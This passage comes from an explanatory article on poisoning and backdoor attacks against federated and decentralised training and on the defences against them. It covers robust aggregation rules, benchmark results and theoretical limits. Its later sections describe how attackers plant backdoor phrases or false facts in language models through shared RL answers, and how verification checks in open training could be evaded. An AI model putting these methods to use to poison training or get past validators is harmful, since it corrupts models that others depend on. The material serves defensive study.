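Without attackers, models trained with the three robust rules learned to recognise only the two or three most common digits. Under the mimic attack, all three rules did worse than plain averaging.

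Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, such as pairs, and applies the robust rule to the group averages. In the example with +1 and −1, about half of the pairs contain one of each and average to 0, so the median becomes 0.

However, with bucketing, one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average. Five attackers among 25 participants are 20% of the total, but if each lands in a different pair, they control five of the 13 group averages, or 38%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that an unlucky shuffle may leave the group averages no more alike than the original updates. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead, which replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. In the paper's experiments, this method estimated the true average more accurately than bucketing.

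### Limiting the size of updates

Norm clipping keeps the direction of every update but caps its length. If M is the longest length the server allows, it replaces an update Δ with

Δ ÷ max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

With a length limit of M = 2, an update of length 20 shrinks to a tenth of its size, and one of length 1.5 is unchanged. Shrinking long updates defeats the simplest way to replace a shared model in a single round, which depends on sending a greatly enlarged update. It does not stop an attacker who sends normal-sized poisoned updates in many rounds. The server also has to choose M, and a value low enough to restrain attackers may slow honest training.

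Centred clipping limits how far each update can lie from the previous round's combined update, so attackers can't pull the model far in any one round. It kept 91.5% accuracy under the mimic attack without bucketing, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use. But they leave open how to set the limit automatically.

### FoolsGold and suspicious similarity

All rules that rely on a majority fail if one attacker can register enough fake participants, known as sybils. In an example from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), ten honest participants each have images of a different digit, and two sybils have images of 1 labelled 7. With plain averaging, the model reads 96% of 1s as 7s. The sybils are only two of the twelve participants, but they outnumber the one participant with correctly labelled 1s.

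Their defence, FoolsGold, reverses Auror's assumption and suspects participants who are too alike. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Add up all the updates each participant has sent so far. A single update depends heavily on which examples the participant happened to draw, but the total shows what they are consistently training towards.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of totals. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The calculation uses only the model's final layer and can give more weight to its most influential parameters.
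3. Find each participant's highest similarity to anyone else. If an honest participant resembles a sybil who in turn resembles another sybil even more closely, reduce the honest participant's score. The paper calls this pardoning.
4. Give each participant a weight of 1 minus their highest remaining similarity. Scale the weights so that the largest is 1, then use a steep function to push the others towards 0 or 1.

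Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest participant's highest similarity is 0.30, to one of the sybils. Pardoning multiplies 0.30 by 0.30/0.95, which gives 0.09. The honest participant's weight is then 0.91, and the sybils' weights are about 0.05. Scaling raises the honest participant's weight to 1 and lowers the sybils' weights to 0.

FoolsGold doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. It prevented the attack even when 990 sybils joined ten honest participants, whereas Multi-Krum failed once sybils made up more than about a third of the total. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there were no other malicious updates for the attacker's to resemble, and in one such test it wrongly penalised an honest participant. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a defence like Multi-Krum. Most of their experiments left out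 the history of past updates and the parameter weighting, which they tested separately, so the main results don't cover the complete design. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found that FoolsGold also resisted sybils much better than plain averaging on CIFAR-10.

Sybils who know about FoolsGold can make their updates look different from one another. Suppose two sybils want to send (1, 0). If they send (1, 3) and (1, −3) instead, their cosine similarity is −0.8, but the two updates still add up to (2, 0). Fung and colleagues discuss this strategy themselves, and Zhao and colleagues, who proposed a rival defence in 2019, make a similar objection.

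### Looking for attackers in groups and directions

DeepSight and FLAME, both from 2022, also group similar participants but use more information than Auror does. The descriptions here follow the survey by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who built the FLPoison benchmark.

DeepSight tries to infer what kind of data each participant trained on. The server feeds random inputs to each participant's model and compares the scores. It also measures how much the update changes each output in the final layer. Honest participants usually change more of the outputs noticeably, probably because their data are more varied. The server groups participants whose models seem to come from similar data and removes groups with too many suspicious members. This should protect some honest participants with unusual data, but one with examples of only a single class could still look like an attacker.

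FLAME clusters updates by direction and drops those that point away from the main group. It clips the rest to their median length, so the server doesn't have to choose a fixed limit. It then adds random noise to the model to erase any remaining backdoor. More noise removes more of the backdoor but also makes the model less accurate, so FLAME estimates the smallest amount that will work.

DnC, from the 2021 paper that introduced the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, tries to detect colluding attackers. The server takes a random subset of the parameters, subtracts the average update, and finds the direction in which participants' updates differ most. It then removes the participants whose updates lie furthest from the average in that direction.

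DnC can expose attackers whom Auror would miss. Suppose honest values for each of 100 parameters vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the attackers shift every value by 0.5. That shift is too small to identify them from any single parameter. Along the direction of the combined shift, however, the attackers are 0.5 × √100 = 5 away from the honest average, while the honest participants still have a standard deviation of 1. With non-IID data, the largest differences may be between honest participants, and DnC could then remove some of them instead of the attackers.

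### Clean data at the server

The defences so far use only what participants send. FLTrust gives the server a small clean dataset of its own, typically 100 examples. In each round, the server trains on these examples to produce a reference update, g₀, and gives every participant a trust score:

S_i = max(0, cosine similarity of g_i and g₀)

An update that points away from the reference gets a score of 0. The server rescales all the others to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by trust:

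combined update = (1 / Σ S_j) · Σ S_i · (‖g₀‖ / ‖g_i‖) · g_i

Suppose g₀ is (3, 4), which has length 5. An honest update of (4, 3) gets a trust score of 0.96. An attacker's update of (−30, −40) gets 0. An attacker's update of (0, 50) gets 0.8 because it points in roughly the same direction as g₀, but the server shrinks it to (0, 5) before averaging.

FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority because the reference doesn't come from the participants. Cao and colleagues tested it on IID digits with 60% of participants malicious, using an attack designed against it. The error rate was 4%, the same as for plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of participants malicious, a backdoor attack with enlarged updates succeeded 100% of the time against plain averaging, 96% against both the median and the trimmed mean, 7% against Krum and 2% against FLTrust.

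Collaboration is still worthwhile in this set-up. On non-IID digits, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. But the 100 examples have to be clean, and Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust works well only if they don't differ too much from the participants' data as a whole. A phone keyboard company could probably write 100 suitable sentences, but a group of hospitals might find it harder to agree on 100 patients' records that the server is allowed to keep.

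### Asking participants to test the updates

If the server has no clean data, it can ask participants to test each other's updates on their own data. In Zhao and colleagues' method, the server averages the updates in small groups and sends each resulting model to several participants who did not contribute to it. These testers report only whether the model correctly classifies their examples of each class. Yes-or-no answers limit a dishonest tester to one vote, whereas a numerical score could be inflated without limit. The server then gives less weight to models that receive negative reports, but a few such reports have little effect because honest testers will sometimes be wrong.

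With non-IID data, a participant with no images of 7 can't tell whether a model misclassifies 7s, so the server assigns each test to participants with suitable data. This requires several participants to have examples of each class. Averaging updates before testing saves time, but an honest participant grouped with an attacker loses influence.

*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) also asks participants to validate models. To stop a malicious tester from reconstructing someone's private data from their update, it gives testers only mixtures of updates. In one version, each mixture is mainly one participant's update, plus contributions from similar updates. In the other, it is the average of a cluster of updates. The mixtures are supposed to hide individual data without mixing too many honest and malicious updates.

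A tester reports how much the mixture reduces the loss on each class compared with the previous shared model. The server ranks mixtures by their worst class and keeps the updates used in the top half. Suppose mixture A reduces the loss by 0.1 on each of ten digits. Mixture B reduces it by 0.4 on nine digits and increases it by 1.5 on the tenth. B has the larger average reduction, 0.21 compared with 0.1, but A ranks higher because B increases the loss on one digit. Reporting by class also makes honest testers with different data agree more closely, so the server can filter out results that look invented. Kabir and colleagues report that FLShield outperforms existing defences and resists attackers who know how it works.

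Testing by participants will miss a backdoor if none of their examples contain the trigger. Zhao and colleagues deliberately exclude backdoors that depend on a pattern of pixels, arguing that an attacker can't easily add the pattern to an honest participant's inputs. That may be true of photographs on someone's phone, but a sticker on a road sign would appear in the camera images of every car that passes it.

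### How the defences did in the same benchmark

FLPoison tested most of these defences under the same conditions. The figures below are averages over seven attacks that start from poisoned data, both training methods, and IID and non-IID data. A dash means the defence failed to run properly with its settings.

| Defence | MNIST: attack success | MNIST: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: accuracy |
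|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76.7% | 89.6% | 57.9% | 64.2% |
| Norm clipping | 75.6% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 70.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2% | 89.0% | 62.2% | 69.8% |
| DnC | 53.2% | 86.9% | 17.6% | 69.5% |
| FoolsGold | 47.9% | 49.9% | – | – |
| Median | 42.4% | 90.1% | 54.5% | 73.7% |
| Auror | 42.1% | 90.5% | 26.5% | 64.9% |
| DeepSight | 35.7% | 96.1% | – | – |
| Krum | 29.1% | 88.4% | 9.0% | 61.8% |
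| FLAME | 22.2% | 95.3% | 17.9% | 67.8% |
| FLTrust | 18.8% | 94.2% | 46.3% | 71.3% |

The ranking depends heavily on the dataset. FLTrust was the best defence on MNIST, but nearly half of the attacks on it succeeded on CIFAR-10. DnC did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Krum was the best at stopping attacks on CIFAR-10, but its model was less accurate than one trained with plain averaging. FLAME is the only defence in the table that kept attack success below 25% on both datasets, which makes it the safest choice here against poisoned data.

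FLTrust did much worse in the benchmark than in its inventors' own test, where a backdoor on CIFAR-10 succeeded 2% of the time. In the benchmark's FedOpt runs, attacks succeeded about 45% of the time even though 20% of participants were malicious, as in the original test, so a larger share of attackers doesn't explain the difference. The benchmark also used other attacks and a larger network. Perhaps FLTrust gives a high trust score to an update that carries a backdoor but also helps with the main task, because such an update points in nearly the same direction as an honest one.

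Norm clipping made almost no difference to attack success, which isn't surprising because most of the seven attacks don't depend on sending very large updates.

The next table separates IID from non-IID data on MNIST. Each figure is the average of the benchmark's results for the two training methods.

| Defence | Attack success, IID | Attack success, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 84.3% | 69.1% |
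| FLAME | 9.1% | 35.3% |
| Krum | 15.9% | 42.4% |
| Auror | 16.3% | 68.1% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 17.1% |
| DeepSight | 24.8% | 46.6% |
| Median | 40.3% | 44.5% |
| DnC | 48.7% | 57.7% |
| FoolsGold | 67.2% | 28.6% |

FLAME, Krum and Auror all did better than FLTrust when participants had similar data, but worse when the data differed (non-IID). FLTrust's results hardly changed, because it compares participants with the server's own data and not with each other. FoolsGold did much better with non-IID data, as its design would suggest. But the model's accuracy in those runs was only 62.4% with one training method and 24.8% with the other, so FoolsGold often stopped the attack but left a nearly useless model.

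The defences rank differently against attacks that alter updates directly and aim only to reduce accuracy. FLTrust had the highest average accuracy, with 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10, followed by DnC with 83.3% and 69.8%. Plain averaging scored 62.4% and 57.2%. Krum was less accurate than plain averaging on MNIST, at 58.4%, although it was one of the better defences against poisoned data.

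The training method can also change how the defences rank. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, these attacks left FLTrust with 69.3% accuracy and DnC with 52.3% when participants took one step per round. When they took several steps, DnC had 75.4% and FLTrust 70.8%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues think several local steps make it easier to tell harmful updates from small random differences. However, the one-step runs also appear to have had 48% malicious participants, compared with 20% in the others, so it is hard to separate the effect of the training method from that of the share of attackers.

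A 48% share of attackers is also more than some of the defences are guaranteed to withstand. Krum requires 2f + 2 to be less than n, but with 24 attackers among 50 participants, both values are 50. Bucketing requires 2f + 2 to be less than n divided by the group size, which fails in both set-ups even with groups of two. Bucketing had the highest attack success rate on MNIST, 81.2%, but the benchmark did not test it under the conditions it was designed for. In a separate comparison on MNIST, increasing the share of attackers from 10% to 48% lowered accuracy under direct attacks on the updates by about 35% for Krum, 20% for FLAME, and 1% for FLTrust and DnC.

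The defences differ widely in running time. With a small network, Krum and the other simple robust rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, DnC 735 times and FoolsGold 1,634 times. DeepSight took about 1.7 million times as long, largely because it tests every participant's model on up to 20,000 random inputs.

### Why some error remains under any rule

A better rule could improve on these results, but only up to a point. Suppose five participants each have one number, and the server wants the average of the honest ones. It receives

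0, 0, 0, 0, 10

If the participant who sent 10 is malicious, the right answer is 0. If that participant is honest and one of those who sent 0 is the attacker, the right answer is (0 + 0 + 0 + 10) ÷ 4 = 2.5. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The best it can do is 1.25, which is wrong by 1.25 either way.

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about training. Let δ be the share of attackers and ζ² a limit on how much honest participants' gradients differ, measured as the average squared distance from their mean. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the final loss exceeds the lowest possible honest loss by at least a constant times

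δζ² / μ

where μ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The theorem covers smooth, strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. More training doesn't help, because the server lacks information, not time. The error disappears only if there are no attackers or if honest participants all have the same gradients.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, object that a fixed limit on the differences is unrealistic. Suppose one participant's gradient is θ and another's is always 0, as can happen when fitting a straight line. The average squared distance from their mean is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ does. They therefore allow the differences to grow with the overall gradient:

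average of ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

Here L_i is the loss of honest participant i, L_H is the average honest loss, and the condition must hold for every θ. G² limits the differences that remain at the best model, and B² limits how fast they grow as θ moves away from it. In the two-participant example, G is 0 and B² is 1.

Suppose f of the n participants are malicious, f is above 0 but below n/2, G is above 0, and the average honest loss is smooth and strongly convex. An algorithm can then guarantee a loss within ε of the best possible only if

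f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

and

ε ≥ (1 / 8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The example with five numbers matches this bound exactly. If each participant's loss is half the squared distance from their number, μ is 1 and B is 0. When 10 is honest, G² is the variance of 0, 0, 0 and 10, which is 18.75. The bound is then 1/8 × 1/3 × 18.75 = 0.78. An answer that is wrong by 1.25 raises the average loss by 1.25² ÷ 2, which is also 0.78.

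The condition on f/n is stricter than the usual requirement of an honest majority. A defence might tolerate any share of attackers below one half if B² is 0, but only a share below a quarter if B² is 2. If 20% of participants are malicious, as in some of the benchmark's runs, no algorithm can offer a guarantee unless B² is below 3. At 48%, B² would have to be below about 0.08, which leaves almost no room for honest participants' differences to grow with the overall gradient.

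These are worst-case results, and a defence can do better on a particular task. In one experiment by Allouah and colleagues, seven honest participants had one data point each, and three others attacked. The model still learned the task under four kinds of attack when the server used a trimmed mean combined with nearest-neighbour mixing. The exact numbers don't carry over to neural networks, whose losses aren't bowl-shaped, but the server still has difficulty telling unusual participants from malicious ones.

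Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way around their bound. A large network may be able to fit every honest participant's data at once, in which case the honest participants' gradients all shrink to zero at the same model. This corresponds to G = 0 and, according to the paper, is typical of realistic settings. As training continues, honest participants' gradients become more alike, which makes harmful updates harder to disguise. The researchers prove that training can then reach the best model, provided that B² is small enough given the share of attackers.

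A server with clean data can also avoid these limits, because the proofs assume that it can't tell which participants are honest. In the example with five numbers, a few trustworthy values of its own would help it decide whether 0 or 2.5 was closer to the truth. Tests run by other participants don't have the same effect, since attackers can lie in those too. The bound by Allouah and colleagues applies to any distributed algorithm, so it should also cover defences that rely on such tests.

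None of these theorems protects against backdoors, because they concern only the loss on honest participants' data. A model can reach the lowest possible loss on those data and still misclassify every input that contains an attacker's trigger.

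## How likely is poisoning in deployed collaborative training?

In most of the experiments described so far, attackers made up 10% to 48% of the participants. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones to reach a 25% share. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, use this example to argue that researchers have greatly overestimated the danger to real systems. Two of the four authors worked at Google, which has an interest in the answer, but the other two had designed the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks and had no obvious reason to play down those attacks.

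### Millions of phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically control up to 0.1% of phones for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into each phone's software. They put the price of a basic phone at about $25, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed, and could probably make more money using the same access to steal bank logins. These limits are informed guesses drawn from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised phones.

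The researchers then tested attacks that try to lower a model's overall accuracy. They used handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase), and the server chose only 25 or 50 participants per round. With plain averaging, the results were:

| Dataset | Participants | Accuracy, no attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
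| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The data-poisoning figures support this, but the model-poisoning figures are less convincing. They also say that a fall from 85% to 78–82% would matter to a commercial service, and two of the drops in the last column are larger than that. The paper's FEMNIST figures are also inconsistent, since its results section gives drops of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

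The accuracy figures are also the highest that each model reached in any round, so a model that reached 73% and then collapsed would still score 73%. With plain averaging, a model poisoner can send an update of almost any size, which can ruin the model the first time the server selects an attacker. In the FEMNIST test, 0.01% is three or four attackers. The chance of selecting one is about 0.5% in any given round, but the chance of selecting at least one over 500 rounds is about 92%. Real systems may select up to 5,000 phones per round, in which case about 39% of rounds would include an attacker. A server could go back to an earlier version of the model, but only if it detected the damage.

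Simple defences make the argument much stronger. With norm clipping, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, no attack at these realistic shares lowered accuracy by more than about one point. In a test with 5,000 rounds and 0.1% of participants carrying out model poisoning, accuracy did not fall with the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, and fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues favour norm clipping because it takes little more computation than averaging. They also recommend limiting how much data each participant can train on, which would restrict attackers who fill their datasets with copies, as the attackers in the Auror paper did.

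According to the same paper, however, real applications at the time used only plain averaging. Norm clipping also requires the server to measure each update, which basic secure aggregation prevents.

### What the phone estimates leave out

These experiments didn't include backdoors. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack on next-word prediction succeeded half the time against plain averaging when the attacker controlled 0.01% of participants. An attacker within the "realistic" limit could therefore have a good chance of making a keyboard suggest a particular brand, even if they couldn't noticeably reduce its accuracy.

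The estimates also assume that the company keeps out fake participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it uses federated learning, but they also cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes an attacker who compromises a few real devices, uses their data to train a generative model, and creates enough artificial data to run many fake participants. This attacker doesn't need to break into thousands of phones, but still has to get the fake participants accepted.

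Many later papers still assume large shares of attackers. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) treats 10% as a low share, and *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake participant for every five genuine ones. *BadSampler* (2024) is an exception, because its attack is designed to work within all the ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

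### Hospitals and banks

In a group of 20 hospitals, one hostile member makes up 5% of the participants. The attacker could be a dishonest member, a hacker inside one hospital's network, or a patient or customer who supplies false data. The server can usually identify every member, and the members could agree to let it inspect their updates, though they may instead use secure aggregation to comply with privacy rules.

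Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical here. Members sign contracts, employ professionals to maintain their software and risk prosecution if they cheat. An outsider would have to stay inside a bank's systems for a long time, whereas most data thieves get in and out quickly. These obstacles make attacks less likely, but the need for long access applies mainly to attacks on overall accuracy, since one round of training can be enough to plant a backdoor.

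Data poisoning by customers seems to be a minor threat to accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated compromised customers who were either spread across many organisations or concentrated in a few, and neither arrangement had any effect, even with plain averaging. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found a negligible loss of accuracy when up to 5% of participants poisoned all their data. Even with 40% of participants malicious, the loss was minor if each poisoned only a quarter of its data. But a targeted attack can succeed with little loss of accuracy, as the partial poisoning that evaded Auror showed.

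### Open networks that train language models

Some projects now let strangers help train language models over the internet. An attacker needs only suitable hardware to join, and because these networks are small, one participant can contribute a large share of the training.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens this way. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but the average round combined updates from only 16.9. One participant therefore made up about 6% of the contributors in a typical round, or 600 times the 0.01% estimated for phones. Each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so running many fake participants would have been expensive.

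Every participant uploads its update to online storage where others can read it. A program called a validator then decides which ones to use:

1. It applies some of the updates to the model one at a time and measures how much each reduces the loss on a small batch of text. It keeps a running ranking, because it can't test everyone in every round.
2. It compares the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. A participant whose update helps more with the other text gets a negative score, since they may have copied someone else's work.
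3. It selects up to 20 of the best-scoring updates. The system scales these relative to their median length before averaging them, so that no single large update can dominate.

An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, so the system left out about seven of them. Those seven weren't necessarily attackers, because the project deliberately kept spare participants and the validator also rejects faulty or low-quality work.

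The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's conventionally trained LLaMA-2-70B. This is good evidence that nobody ruined the model, but little evidence about backdoors, which the validator would miss unless its text contained the trigger.

Auror would be hard to use here, even though the updates are visible. To save bandwidth, each participant sends only the 64 largest values from each block of 4,096, or 1.6%. Participants will often send values for different parameters, so Auror could compare all of them on only a few parameters.

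*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day training run with 330 contributing machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips. A gatekeeper verified each machine's software before admitting it. This should stop casual tampering, but a determined attacker who owns the machine may be able to change the software afterwards or fool the check. The system divided the 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and gave each machine one, so no contributor held the whole model.

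Lidin and colleagues point out that two earlier models trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, accepted only approved participants. This is safer but gives up much of the benefit of an open network. Networks with no central server are even harder to protect, because each participant sees updates from only a few others. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) describes poisoning as an open problem in such networks when participants send updates at irregular times.

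### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Participants can also share text instead of updates. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each question, and a program rewards the correct ones. Training then makes the better answers more likely, according to each one's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for that question) ÷ standard deviation of those rewards

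Suppose an attacker submits a correct answer with an irrelevant phrase added, and three honest participants submit wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the attacker's answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training applies the same advantage to every word in an answer, so it reinforces the phrase along with the correct reasoning.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested poisoning with four participants, one of them malicious, training 1.5-billion-parameter models. After about 40 training steps, the honest participants' models added the attacker's phrase to nearly every answer. Another attack taught models that 2 + 2 = 5, with about 90% success. A third made them use the attacker's software library in more than half of their programs. The attacker could later add harmful code to that library.

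They also proposed two defences. One checks how probable each answer is under the model, and works best if everyone has the same model. The other uses a language model to judge the answers. These stopped all the attacks except one that rewarded correct but needlessly long answers, which more than doubled the length of the honest models' output. A limit on length would reduce that problem. Two of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training, so they have the expertise to find such attacks and an interest in showing that defences work.

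*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a safer arrangement, used for a 32-billion-parameter model, in which strangers' computers wrote the answers and trusted machines did the training. Contributors had to send a compact record of the model's internal activity with every answer. Trusted validators recomputed these records for a random sample of submissions. Recomputing a record can be up to 100 times faster than writing the answer. A fixed formula chose the questions, so contributors couldn't pick easy ones. The system penalised and expelled anyone whose work failed a check.

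A contributor could write an answer without the correct model and then run it through that model to produce a valid record. The validators therefore also check whether the answer's words have the mix of probabilities expected from the correct model. This catches a contributor who uses a smaller, cheaper model for the whole answer, but a short phrase inserted into a long answer might change the statistics too little for the validators to notice.

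Contributors also reported the rewards for their own answers, and the listed check only requires these values to fall within set limits, so a false reward within those limits could apparently pass. Most of the checks seem designed to catch people who want credit for less work, but a saboteur may do all the work honestly apart from one small change.

### Why a successful attack might stay unknown

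A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that attacks on deployed systems are rare. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company whose model is 80% accurate can't tell that it would have reached 85% without poisoning. Backdoors and secure aggregation make attacks even harder to notice, and a company that found poisoning might prefer not to disclose it.

Attempts to influence AI models through the public web are easier to observe. ExecutiveGov, a US government-technology news site, cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Researchers found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. The campaign shows that some groups are willing to try to manipulate AI models, but it isn't an attack on collaborative training. The chatbots may also have found the websites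 by searching the web, in which case the citations wouldn't prove that anyone had poisoned the models' training.

### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data, according to Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a Spanish newspaper article. Article 10 requires checks on where the data came from and how they were collected. The EU has since postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

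The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners issued guidance on AI data security in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, they recommend verifying the origin of data during collection and checking its quality. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan calls for AI in national security to be secure by design and for agencies to share information about threats.

An organisation that collects its own training data can follow this advice directly. In collaborative training, each hospital or bank would have to do the checks itself and prove to the others that it had done them. Phone owners can't reasonably be expected to do the same, so the company has to rely on secure software, limits on each participant's influence and tests of the finished model.
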